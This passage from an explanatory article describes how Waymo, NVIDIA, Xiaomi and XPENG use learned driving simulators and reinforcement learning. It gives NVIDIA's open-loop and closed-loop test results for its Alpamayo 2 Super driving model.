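Waymo says that such simulations prepare its driving system for situations it has not yet encountered, which could mean training, testing or both. Its fleet had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver before the model was announced, so that record can't be credited to the model. According to Response.jp's *Waymo、グーグル・ディープマインドと共同開発の自動運転シミュレーション発表…竜巻や象との遭遇も再現* (2026), Waymo also acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, and it built a more efficient version of the model for them.

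NVIDIA has published more figures, but not from real roads. It says that the last stage of training for Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model with 34 billion parameters that takes images from up to seven cameras, was reinforcement learning. That stage may not have used a learned simulator, since developers can also reward a model for matching recorded drives. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.911 metres from the human driver's path over 6.4 seconds. Closed-loop tests in 913 reconstructed scenes nevertheless revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop figures had missed. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced tools for closed-loop training and reported more than 400,000 downloads of Alpamayo models, which indicates developers' interest but not driving performance.

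Two Chinese manufacturers have come closest to fully combining a reward with a learned simulator, Xiaomi with its camera world model and XPENG with CorrectionPlanner. The published results for both come from simulation.
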